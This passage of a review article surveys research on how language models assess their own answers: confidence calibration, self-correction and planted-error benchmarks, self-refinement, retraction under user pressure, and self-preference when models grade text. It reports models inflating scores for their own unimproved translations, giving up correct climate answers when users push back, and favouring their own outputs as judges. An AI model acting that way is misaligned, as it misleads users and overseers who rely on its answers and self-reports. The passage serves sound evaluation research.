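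Verbal confidence is also less well calibrated than token log-probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27 for verbal confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for log-probabilities. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers calibrated the log-probabilities first.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asks the more basic question of whether verbal confidence estimates correctness at all. The design comes from rodent experiments in which an animal chooses left or right according to a smell, then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts again. In Kumaran's version, a model answers a question and rates its confidence, with no hint of what comes next. Later it sees its answer again and decides whether to send it to a fictitious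 user or reply "I don't know".

Each confidence signal then has two AUROCs, one for separating right answers from wrong ones and one for separating the answers the model sends from those it withholds. Kumaran calls the difference the decision–truth gap. Across eight models and four sets of questions, verbal confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, with an average gap of 0.16. Log-probabilities predicted both about equally well, with an average gap close to zero.

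Four of the models (Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3) answered without writing any reasoning first. For these models, log-probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for verbal confidence. On one set of questions, Gemma 4 rated more than 98% of its answers at 100 out of 100, so its ratings could not separate right from wrong among those answers.

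Verbal confidence could predict a model's decision to withhold an answer better than it predicts correctness even if it were an honest but rough estimate of correctness. If the model withheld every answer it had rated below 60, for example, confidence would predict the decision perfectly and correctness only roughly. So Kumaran took the verbal confidence of the four direct-answering models and removed the part that log-probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but no longer predicted correctness, at 0.49. When Kumaran instead removed the part of log-probabilities that verbal confidence could predict, the remainder still predicted both, at 0.63 for the decision and 0.69 for correctness.

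Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer, and measurements inside two of the models support this. The figures also fit another explanation, that the model may use a single estimate of whether it is right both to state its confidence and to decide whether to stand by its answer. If that estimate is often mistaken, its mistakes will predict the decision but not correctness. Under either explanation, when a model states 90% confidence and then stands by its answer, the user has little more evidence that the answer is correct than the 90% alone provides.

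The advantage of log-probabilities is less clear in reasoning models. In four of seven comparisons, verbal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than log-probabilities did. Kumaran attributes this to a reasoning model's uncertainty being spread over the whole trace, so that the probability of the final answer reflects little of it.

Confidence also seems to affect a model's effort less than its decision to answer. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* compares how much models reasoned at each level of confidence. Anthropic's models often wrote less when confident, while several open models wrote more. Low confidence did not consistently lead to more reasoning in any model.

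### Twenty models with much the same idea of difficulty

A model's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones just because some questions are hard for every model. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) examined whether confidence reflects anything beyond this shared difficulty. They tested 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six sets of questions covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They asked each model whether it could answer each question, yes or no, and separately asked it to answer.

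Some models answer yes much more readily than others, which makes their replies hard to compare. Suppose one model answers yes to 80 questions out of 100 and another to 30, and all 30 are among the 80. The ordinary correlation between their replies is only 0.33, even though the replies show no disagreement about which questions are harder. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation. This method assumes that each model grades the difficulty of each question and answers yes past some threshold, then estimates the correlation between the two models' grades, which is 1 in this example.

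They then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden scales that could account for all the correlations. On the general-knowledge questions, a single scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence, meaning that the models were largely consistent in which questions they treated as hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes. The mathematics and programming results didn't fit the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat that part as exploratory.

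Across all the general-knowledge questions, a question's position on this shared confidence scale correlated at 0.59 with its position on a similar scale of real difficulty, based on the models' actual performance. But much of that correlation came from questions that nearly all the models got right or nearly all got wrong. When Moran and Whiting kept only the questions that divided the models, it fell to 0.23. On the law questions, the correlation was about zero with or without this restriction.

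They also compared the models in pairs to see whether, for example, Claude does better than Gemini on questions that Claude says it can answer and Gemini says it can't. The score for a pair runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that differences in confidence have no relation to differences in performance. The averages were 0.037 for general knowledge, 0.025 for olympiad mathematics and 0.072 for an easier set of mathematics problems. Even these small values partly reflected differences in overall ability, since a pair would score well if the weaker model always said no and the stronger one always said yes. Among pairs with similar accuracy, the relation remained only for the easier mathematics problems.

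The exception arose because models with reasoning training, when asked whether they could solve a problem, often solved it and reported how it went. The relation appeared only when one model in the pair had this training and the other didn't. Moran and Whiting set these cases aside because they were looking for self-knowledge that doesn't depend on doing the task. A user has no reason to exclude them, since confidence that comes from working through a problem is what a user would want.

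The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. Each model gave one yes or no per question, so it could not express partial confidence. The questions were also about ability in general, not about a finished answer in which a model might find a specific mistake. Kadavath and colleagues had found a small effect in the other direction. They trained two similar models to predict what they knew, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own knowledge than the other's.

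Still, Moran and Whiting's results are hard to reconcile with privileged access. For one or two typical models on each set of questions, they repeated the question about ability 20 times and used the share of yes replies as a confidence score. They compared this score with the share of all the models that had said yes. The share across models was better at predicting whether the model would be right in six of seven cases, and practically equal in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the model's own score. Pooling many models has an advantage because it averages out their individual quirks, but one would expect a model with much private knowledge of its own abilities to do better.

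A shared sense of difficulty is still useful for deciding which of one model's answers to check, but much less useful for deciding which of two models to ask.

### Confidence after long reasoning

Working through a problem can make a model's stated confidence more reliable even when it doesn't improve the answer. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, gave 270 questions to DeepSeek R1-32B, a reasoning model, and controlled how much it reasoned before it gave an answer and a confidence figure. They either cut the reasoning short or extended it by adding the word "Wait".

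Without reasoning, the model's verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. A few hundred tokens of reasoning raised this to about 0.80, but accuracy also rose, from 41% to 63%, so the improvement was partly in the answers themselves. The factual questions give clearer evidence that reasoning improved the confidence judgments, because about 220 tokens of it raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy barely changed, from 51% to 53%.

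Podolak and Verma think the reasoning helps because the model writes out alternative answers and can base its confidence on how much they vary. They compared it with semantic entropy, which takes several separate answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how evenly they are spread among the groups. With ten short answers to each factual question, semantic entropy used a similar number of tokens and had an AUROC of 0.89. Showing a model five of its own answers, as Kadavath and colleagues did, probably works for the same reason.

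If the model's confidence comes from what it has written, another reader should be able to infer it from the trace. Podolak and Verma gave DeepSeek's traces to a different model, GPT-4o-mini, and asked it to predict DeepSeek's answers. They used GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty about each answer as a confidence signal. With the longest traces, this signal separated DeepSeek's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own confidence figures.

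Their conclusion that the model has no hidden sense of confidence it could report without reasoning goes too far. The two sets of confidence scores were about equally good, but the correlation between them was only 0.57. Kumaran also found useful information in the log-probabilities of models that hadn't reasoned. A more modest conclusion is that this model couldn't put much of its uncertainty into words until it had reasoned, and by then an outside reader could judge its answers about as well as it could.

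More reasoning doesn't always make a model's confidence more reliable. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that models became more confident in their chosen option when they reasoned first, especially when that option was wrong. The paper links this to token-by-token prediction. Once a model has written an argument for option B, "B" becomes the likely continuation, even if the argument is bad. Reasoning may therefore help when it compares several answers, but may only add confidence when it argues for one.

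### Chatbots in ordinary use

Most people who use chatbots never ask for a confidence figure and instead judge an answer by how it sounds and what caveats it includes. Researchers quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* found overconfidence by asking chatbots about things they couldn't look up, such as the winners of the next Academy Awards or what a hand-drawn picture was meant to show. They point out that a question such as the population of London is a poor test, because a chatbot can look up the answer and be rightly certain.

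*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, covers ordinary answers from current products. Over ten weeks, Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day. Its staff then examined the repeated answers to 22 of the questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored whether the answers were accurate, whether the chatbot expressed uncertainty, whether it recognised when its information might be out of date, and whether it gave materially the same answer each time.

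Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. The errors were often failures to express doubt. Some chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all of it. Such an answer may be accurate for England but still mislead a reader in Scotland, because nothing in it shows that it is incomplete.

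Asking the same question again on another day is a crude way to compare several answers, and a changed answer is a good reason to check. But an answer can also change because the chatbot has found a new web page or the company has updated the model. In an earlier trial, Full Fact identified 39 major errors in five months of questions about false claims online. Most of the models it asked, for example, wrongly said that an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight was real. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, but often they were citing Full Fact's own articles and had not caught the mistake themselves.

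Models can also misjudge their overall ability. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, describes quick experiments from December 2026 with the latest models. Without the hidden instructions that normally tell a chatbot which model it is, Claude models identified themselves as Claude but couldn't identify their version or whether they were one of the larger or smaller models in the range. Variengien also asked models to estimate their score on the Epoch Capability Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Recent models' estimates were too low. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and Haiku 5.5, from the bottom of its range, gave similar estimates.

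Variengien then gave the models web access and let them write and run code to test themselves, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from a model working out when its training data ended and inferring that it must be newer than it had thought, not from its test results.

These underestimates are compatible with the overconfidence found in other studies, because a model can be overconfident in particular answers and still rate its abilities as those of an older, weaker model. Variengien suggests that models' self-assessments may depend more on descriptions of earlier models in their training text than on their own performance. That would also fit Moran and Whiting's finding that models have rough knowledge of what language models can do, but little knowledge of how they differ from one another.

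### A good figure beside a bad critique

Even a very accurate confidence score is not evidence that the critique accompanying it is good. Moran and Whiting built a simple statistical classifier that used surface features of the question and of the text a model wrote while deciding whether it could answer, such as length and words like "maybe", "wait" and "stuck". On the law questions, the classifier predicted whether Gemini Flash would be right with an AUROC of 0.79, while the model's own yes and no replies scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The classifier had the advantage of learning from examples with known outcomes, but it could not judge whether anything in the text was true. Hesitant wording can therefore signal an error even when the stated reasons for doubt are wrong.

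It is equally possible for a model to do the reverse and give a good confidence figure with a worthless explanation. In the earlier multiplication of 17 by 24, suppose the model added 340 and 58 instead of 340 and 68. If it then rates its confidence at 20% but identifies the 340 as the mistake, it has correctly signalled a wrong answer but misidentified the error, and a user who followed its critique would change the correct number. The model would still do well on every test of confidence described here, because they compare only the confidence figure with the answer key.

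## Experiments in which models find and fix their own mistakes

Correction experiments are harder for a model than confidence tests, because a model that misunderstands its mistake will usually revise the answer wrongly. They are also easy to design badly, and several early ones made self-correction look much better than it was.

### Gains that depended on the answer key

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer without outside feedback such as a test result, tool output or a known solution. By 2023, several studies had reported large gains from asking models to review their work and try again. Huang, Chen and colleagues reran some of these methods in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) and found that the gains had other causes.

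Huang and colleagues kept the usual procedure, in which a model answers a question, reviews its answer and writes feedback, then answers again with the feedback in view, for up to two rounds. In the earlier studies, software compared each answer with the answer key and ended the process as soon as the answer was right. A model therefore could not change a right answer to a wrong one, and its accuracy could not fall. Huang and colleagues did not use the answer key during the process, so the models had to decide for themselves whether to keep an answer. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

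| Model and test | First answer | After review, with the key | After two reviews, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

GPT-3.5's 14-point gain on common sense questions required little skill. Each question has five options, so once an answer is ruled out, only four remain. Guessing at random among the untried options would raise accuracy from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds.

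Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the mathematics problems. Its changes more often made a right answer wrong than corrected a wrong one. The wrong options on the common-sense questions are plausible, and asking the model to look for problems seems to have pushed it towards one of them. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't properly judge whether their reasoning was correct.

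The evidence that reviewing does harm is weaker for the stronger models, because the researchers tested them on only 200 questions from each of these sets. With one wording of the review request, GPT-4-Turbo's mathematics score fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question. The safer conclusion is that these models gained nothing from reviewing their work.

Huang and colleagues also found two less obvious sources of false gains, extra attempts and a poor first prompt. Three copies of a model that debated their answers scored 83.0% after producing nine responses, but a simple majority vote among nine separate responses scored 88.2%. In an earlier study of writing text from a list of concepts, self-correction had raised the score from 44% to 67%, but the request for feedback described the task better than the original instructions had. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller description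 in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

Since then, developers have trained models to reason at length by rewarding correct final answers. These models can abandon a bad step before they answer, which the models of 2023 rarely did. The clearest measurements of this change come from an experiment with planted errors.

### The self-correction blind spot

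A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the necessary knowledge or because it has that knowledge but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguishes these two cases by putting the same error in two places.

Suppose the question is 1 + 1. In one condition, Tsui writes "The answer is 3" as the start of the model's own reply and lets the model continue. In the example given, the model simply ends its reply there. In the other condition, the user's message contains both the question and "The answer is 3". The model now objects that the answer is 2. A model that corrects the user's error and not its own must have had the knowledge it needed. Tsui calls this failure the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

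blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

On very easy questions like this one, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the user had made the error and 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%.

The benchmark has 286 of these very easy questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems into which another model had inserted a reasoning error, and 448 harder problems with real errors made by language models. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Few closed models allow a researcher to write the start of their reply, but Tsui tested two from Anthropic that do. Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged 52.5% and the larger Sonnet 4 averaged 41.4%. Sonnet 4 still had the problem despite its greater ability, and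 it did worst on the easiest questions.

Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply. This cut the average blind spot of the open models by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could evidently correct most of these errors once prompted to continue.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the conversations that developers use to train assistants, which mostly show polished answers. In five common collections, the typical example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "hmm". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

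Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies than with errors in the user's message. Qwen3-32B can run with or without a reasoning trace. Without one, it recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its reply. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79%, and letting it reason raised it to 89%. The 2023 finding that models cannot correct their reasoning therefore no longer holds in general, at least for errors that someone else has planted.

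"Blind spot" may also be too strong a term. When a reply already contains a complete answer, the model will most likely stop there. When the error is in a user's message, the model has to write a new reply. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of whose error it is from the effect of starting a new turn. "Wait" may work largely because it keeps the model from stopping. Someone who asks a chatbot to check its answer also gives it a new turn, so the 64.5% doesn't measure how often critiques fail when a user asks for them.

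The results also don't show how "Wait" affects correct work, because every item contains an error and there are no false alarms to count.

Planted errors also differ from a model's own. When Tsui took mistakes that three small open models had made and put them in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models could have caught the errors they corrected here when they first made them, but didn't. The other errors may have been beyond their ability, which would fit the argument from shared weights. Some of the problems were olympiad-level, but leaving out the two hardest sets raised the range for mathematics only to between 10% and 13%. For small models, then, most real errors seem not to be simple ones like 1 + 1 = 3.

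### A mathematical explanation that fails

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) explain the blind spot formally by treating an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state. A matrix J describes how the disturbance changes from one token to the next, and the product of these matrices gives its effect over the whole text. The spectral radius of the product, ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. It determines whether a disturbance grows or dies away when the product is applied repeatedly. Petrova and Vejsiu claim to prove that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1.

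They add that a word such as "Wait" will trigger a correction only if its own effect on the internal state, κ, satisfies

κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

The two results are inconsistent. According to the paper, blind spots occur only when ρ is 1 or more. In that range the threshold for κ is zero or negative, so any word should work, and the paper calls the threshold "vacuous". To explain why "Wait" works, the paper uses a ρ of 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.05/1.95, or about 0.026, compared with a κ of 0.243 for "Wait". But by the first result, a model with a ρ of 0.95 has no blind spot to correct. The proof of the threshold also contains an error, since it derives that κ must be *below* the limit and then concludes that it must be above it.

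Petrova and Vejsiu report that their measured values of ρ closely match the blind spots of real models. Even if they do, the correlation would still need an explanation. Tsui's explanation, based on training examples, is less ambitious and better supported. The evidence for it includes an experiment in which fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of reasoning that contained corrections removed most of one model's blind spot.

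### Changes of course in reasoning traces

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found that models do worse when they write "Wait" themselves, even though adding the word for them helps a lot. They trained small Qwen and Llama models by rewarding right answers and collected over a million reasoning traces, at many stages of training, on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and a sliding-block puzzle called Rush Hour. GPT-4o marked the traces in which the model changed its approach partway through, with a phrase like "wait, let's reconsider". Its labels agreed well with human judges' labels.

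Only 6.31% of traces contained a change of course. In the smallest model, traces with a change were right 2.6% of the time and the others 16.4%. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the model changed course most often on Rush Hour, which it almost never solved. The figures for mathematics alone are fairer:

| Model | Traces with a change of course | Right with a change | Right without |
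|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.7% | 14% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 28% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.0% | 28% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 34% | 66% |

Crosswords were a partial exception, because the smallest model was right more often after changing course. But the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the difficulty of each clue. "Aha!" moments were even rarer under a stricter definition, which requires that the model had consistently failed on a problem earlier in training, had rarely changed course on it, and now did better when it changed course.

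Models probably change course more often on hard problems and on attempts that are already going badly, so a low success rate after a change of course doesn't show that the change caused the failures. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, the gap in success rate between attempts with and without a change of course shrank from 18 points to about 8 for the smallest model in mathematics. Part of the remaining gap may come from attempts that had gone wrong before the model wrote "wait".

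D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro directly tested the effect of reconsidering by having the smallest model attempt each problem twice, the second time with an added sentence telling it to wait, reconsider and think step by step. They did this for every problem, so whether the model reconsidered did not depend on how much difficulty it was having. Its accuracy rose by 8.41 points in mathematics, from 32.2% to 40.6%, but by only 0.45 points on crosswords and almost nothing on Rush Hour.

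The gain was larger where the model had been most uncertain. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p, summed over all possible next tokens. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when one token is nearly certain. They averaged it over each answer and counted the top fifth of answers as uncertain. Even in these cases, changes of course that the model made by itself did not reliably help.

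The gain of 8.41 points is the net result of the second attempt correcting 50,574 wrong answers and making 23,500 right answers wrong. The model started with about 217,000 wrong answers and 103,000 right ones, so it corrected 23% of the wrong answers and made 23% of the right ones wrong. It gained overall only because it had more wrong answers to correct. At the same rates, a model that was right half the time would gain nothing, and one that was right 80% of the time would fall to about 66%.

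A stronger model would probably spoil a smaller share of its right answers, so these rates won't carry over exactly. But they help explain why a second look can raise a weak model's accuracy and lower GPT-4's. They also explain why uncertainty is useful for choosing when to intervene, since a retry does less harm when the first answer was probably wrong. The main comparison is with the first attempt rather than with a retry that lacked the added sentence, so some of the gain may come simply from trying again.

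Tsui's results are therefore compatible with these. Tsui inserted "Wait" immediately after a known error that the model could usually correct. In the ordinary traces, the model wrote such phrases when it was struggling, often with problems beyond its ability. The word can help a model correct an error only if it already has the knowledge to do so.

Readers of a trace do better to treat "wait, let me check" as a sign of trouble than of insight, which agrees with Moran and Whiting's finding that hesitant words help to predict wrong answers. The phrase is still useful, because readers can use it to find passages to check. It can also be part of a genuine check, but readers can't tell from the phrase whether one will follow. Tsui found that after a planted error in a mathematics solution, the reasoning model QwQ began its next sentence with "Wait" in 73% to 77% of cases. Yet Chen and colleagues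 had found that the checks QwQ made after reaching an answer, which used similar phrases, corrected nothing.

The evidence on traces is thinnest for large reasoning models. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1, but they reported its rate of changes as no more than 0.25% in one place and nearly 5% in another. Their method also relies on explicit phrases, so it would miss corrections the model didn't state.

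### Writing test questions under explicit rules

*Illusions of reflection* uses a task with countless acceptable answers and explicit rules for judging them, whereas most of these experiments use questions with one right answer. Eight models from 2025 or earlier, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, had to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions used in psychology. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

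A valid question was clear and fairly simple, had a single right answer and a tempting wrong one, and didn't copy or lightly alter a question from the published tests. In half of the sessions, the models had to invent four new questions, and in the other half they had to find four existing trick questions that weren't in the tests. Three language models then judged each question, and it failed if any of them rejected it.

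For each failed question, the model explained what had gone wrong and wrote advice to itself in three forms (keywords, an explanation and step-by-step instructions). It then retried with each form of advice, and once with none. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the approximate share of failed questions that a retry replaced with a valid one.

| Task | Valid at first | Valid after reflection | Success rate of retries |
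|---|---|---|---|
| Invent questions | 17% | 28% | 13% |
| Find existing questions | 29% | 60% | 44% |
| Both | 23% | 44% | 27% |

The rise from 23% to 44% has the same weakness as the gains that Huang and colleagues examined. The judges told the models which questions had failed, and only those were revised, so the score could not fall. When the models had to invent questions, a retry after reflection succeeded less often than a first attempt. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the retries include more of the difficult cases, but it gives little sign that the models learned from their own criticism.

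Trying again without advice worked about as well as trying again with keywords or instructions. With explanations, models corrected roughly one more answer overall, but the advantage was not statistically significant in six of the eight models. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from having another attempt. Models marketed for reasoning gained no more than the others.

Of the failed retries, 85% repeated the original kind of failure. A few kinds were very common, so many would recur by chance, and the researchers estimated that chance alone would produce a rate of 75%. The tendency to repeat a mistake is real, but it adds about 11 points to the rate expected by chance.

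While restating the rule against copying, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that spread across a lake. The model reasoned that the riddle was widely shared but not part of the tests, although it is one of the standard questions. On its second attempt, the model justified and submitted the same riddle again. The researchers note that models can list the standard questions when asked, so o4-mini probably knew enough to see that its choice broke the rule.

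A closed question can hide this kind of failure. A model that learns its answer is wrong can eliminate that option and may reach the right one without understanding its mistake. When the model has to invent a riddle, learning that one attempt is invalid eliminates almost nothing. To do better, it has to apply the rule it broke while still obeying the others, and if it doesn't, the same violation will be visible in the new riddle. Retries worked much better when the models chose from existing questions than when they could write anything, which fits this explanation.

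On a sample of verdicts, the judges agreed only moderately with two graduate students, scoring 0.54 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pass rates probably also looked worse because a single objection was enough to fail an attempt. But these faults in the judging would affect first attempts and retries alike, so they can't easily explain why the form of self-criticism mattered so little.

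### Revisions that read better but are no more accurate

A revision can also improve the wrong thing. In *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), six models translated sentences from Yoruba, Igbo, Javanese and Armenian into English. Each model then listed the errors in its translation and revised it, for up to ten rounds. The model deducted 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, down to a minimum score of −25. Software kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version.

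The researchers used an automatic scorer to measure accuracy against reference translations. Over ten rounds, GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own translations increasingly high scores, but their measured accuracy did not improve. Fluency and ease of understanding, measured with a separate scorer, improved for both models and for GPT-3.5.

GPT-4 was given a Yoruba sentence about some four-month-old mice that no longer have diabetes. Its first translation referred to "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which a human marker and GPT-4 both scored at −11. After two revisions, the translation read "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". This was a little neater but still wrong about the animal, its age and the course of the disease. The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now found no errors and gave it 0.

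Xu and colleagues define bias as the average amount by which a model's scores for its own work exceed the true scores. A graduate student marked 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models, before and after ten rounds of revision. GPT-4's bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The student's marks did not measurably improve for any of the three models.

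The procedure makes some of this increase inevitable. If software keeps a revision only when the model's score goes up, the score can never fall, even if the model scores at random. Repeatedly selecting the highest score also favours versions that the model has overrated. This is a good reason to distrust such a procedure in practice, where the same model often writes the work and decides when it is good enough. Self-preference may make the problem worse. When the models merely rephrased another system's translations in their own style, the translations got worse, but the models scored them more generously.

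Xu and colleagues then replaced the models' feedback with feedback from a program that had access to the reference translation. This feedback gave an error's location, type and severity, but not the correction. All three models improved. On the sentence about the mice, GPT-4's human score rose from −11 to −2 and then to −1, and it correctly gave the mice's age as four months. Its Yoruba was evidently good enough to correct its mistakes once it had their locations. In this case it lacked the ability to find the errors, which is the main job of a critique.

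Self-refinement could work where faults were easy to see. In a task that required a text to include about 30 given concepts, GPT-3.5 included them all in 2% of cases at first and about 20% after five rounds. It improved little after that, and its estimate of its own success had risen much faster than its actual success. The models are old and handled the tested languages poorly, so the effects may differ in size in current systems.

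### Retraction under pressure

In all of these experiments, a researcher asks the model to look for errors. In ordinary conversation, a user is more likely to object that an answer is wrong. The model may then change the answer and apologise, but the apology is also a self-assessment and can be false.

In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented tests of AI models on climate science at the COP31 conference in Türkiye. *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly. In one experiment, the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the three kinds of pressure they used: simple disagreement, a claim to be an expert, and arguments with invented evidence. All 15 models gave up a significant share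 of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection.

The headline of IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) means that every model gave way on some questions, not that any model gave way on all of them. As Illingworth points out, the UNESCO report gives no results by model for this experiment, so readers can't tell how much the models differed. Illingworth ran a similar test with three false statements, 27 conversations and current versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only ChatGPT weakened. After Illingworth claimed to be a scientist, it stopped saying that the false statement was wrong. The test is small, but it suggests that some products resist pressure much better than others.

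These retractions can't have come from finding a mistake, because the original answers were correct. allAfrica (2026) quotes Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, as saying that the models often "sound really authoritative" even though they are not always right. A model can sound just as authoritative when it retracts a correct answer as when it first gives it. Huang and colleagues' results may include a milder form of the same effect, since asking a model to find problems in an answer suggests that there are some.

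Models are sometimes right to give in when a user challenges their answer. *SycEval*, a study of how readily models give in to users, challenged older versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on mathematics and medical advice. The models changed their answers to agree with the user in 58% of cases. The change led to a right answer in 44% of all cases and to a wrong one in 15%. But the user may deserve the credit for the corrections, because the objection pointed to the right answer.

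A retraction is evidence of an error only if the model retracts a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a user challenges every answer without knowing which are wrong. If the model retracts 80% of its wrong answers and 60% of its right ones (rates invented for illustration), then out of every 100 answers it retracts 8 wrong ones and 54 right ones. A retraction therefore raises the chance that an answer was wrong only from 10% to about 13%. An admission of error can be as uninformative as a claim of success, and a user who discarded every answer this model retracted would mostly discard correct ones.

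## Comparisons of how models grade their own text and other text

Xu and colleagues' models may have overrated their own translations because the wording was familiar to them. Researchers can test this by having a model grade both its own work and other models' work. The answer matters beyond self-assessment because developers now routinely use language models as graders, both to compare models and to supply rewards in training.

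### Familiarity and self-recognition

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) was one of two papers that year that began the debate. It proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that a model's own text has low perplexity for that model, and that graders give higher scores to text that has low perplexity for them. If both claims are true, a model will favour its own text even when it doesn't know that it wrote it.

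In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed that models favour their own writing because they recognise it. They found that the better a model was at identifying its own text, the more strongly it preferred that text.

The two hypotheses overlap, since a model might recognise its own text by how predictable it is, but they make different predictions. If familiarity is the cause, a model should favour another model's text as much as its own when it finds both equally predictable. If recognition is the cause, it should favour the other model's text less, and telling it who wrote a text might change the score.

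### Allowing for quality

A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate this reason from bias with a simple formula. Let δ be how much better the model's answer is than a rival's, and b the model's bias towards its own answer. The chance that the model picks its own answer is

σ(δ + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

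and an unbiased grader would pick it with a chance of σ(δ). Self-preference is the average difference between the two. If the answers are equally good and b is 0.4, for example, the model picks its own answer 60% of the time instead of 50%.

A "gold judgement", which combined the verdicts of three other models, served as an estimate of what an unbiased grader would choose. It was an imperfect standard, agreeing with human judges 74% of the time on 100 pairs of answers.

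Even so, the correction can reverse a conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's in 52.3% of cases, but Qwen's answers were better in 54.5% of cases according to the gold judgement, so Qwen had, if anything, underrated them. Without the correction, Qwen would seem to favour itself slightly, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers in only 50.0% of cases.

Chen and colleagues also report that small models favour their own answers much more than large models do. The smallest Qwen model they tested picked its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the gold judgement did, and a model 28 times its size only 2.1 points more often. This may have little to do with self-preference. A grader that can't tell good answers from bad and guesses will pick its own half of the time. If the gold judgement picks those answers only 8% of the time, the gap will be 42 points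 even without any self-preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, cite a study by Roytburg and colleagues that attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to graders' difficulty in assessing the answers.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to control for quality by comparing only answers that were about equally good. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then chose between its own answer and another model's twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and the researchers counted only choices that were the same both times. As a baseline, they measured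 how often the model chose a given answer when neither answer was its own.

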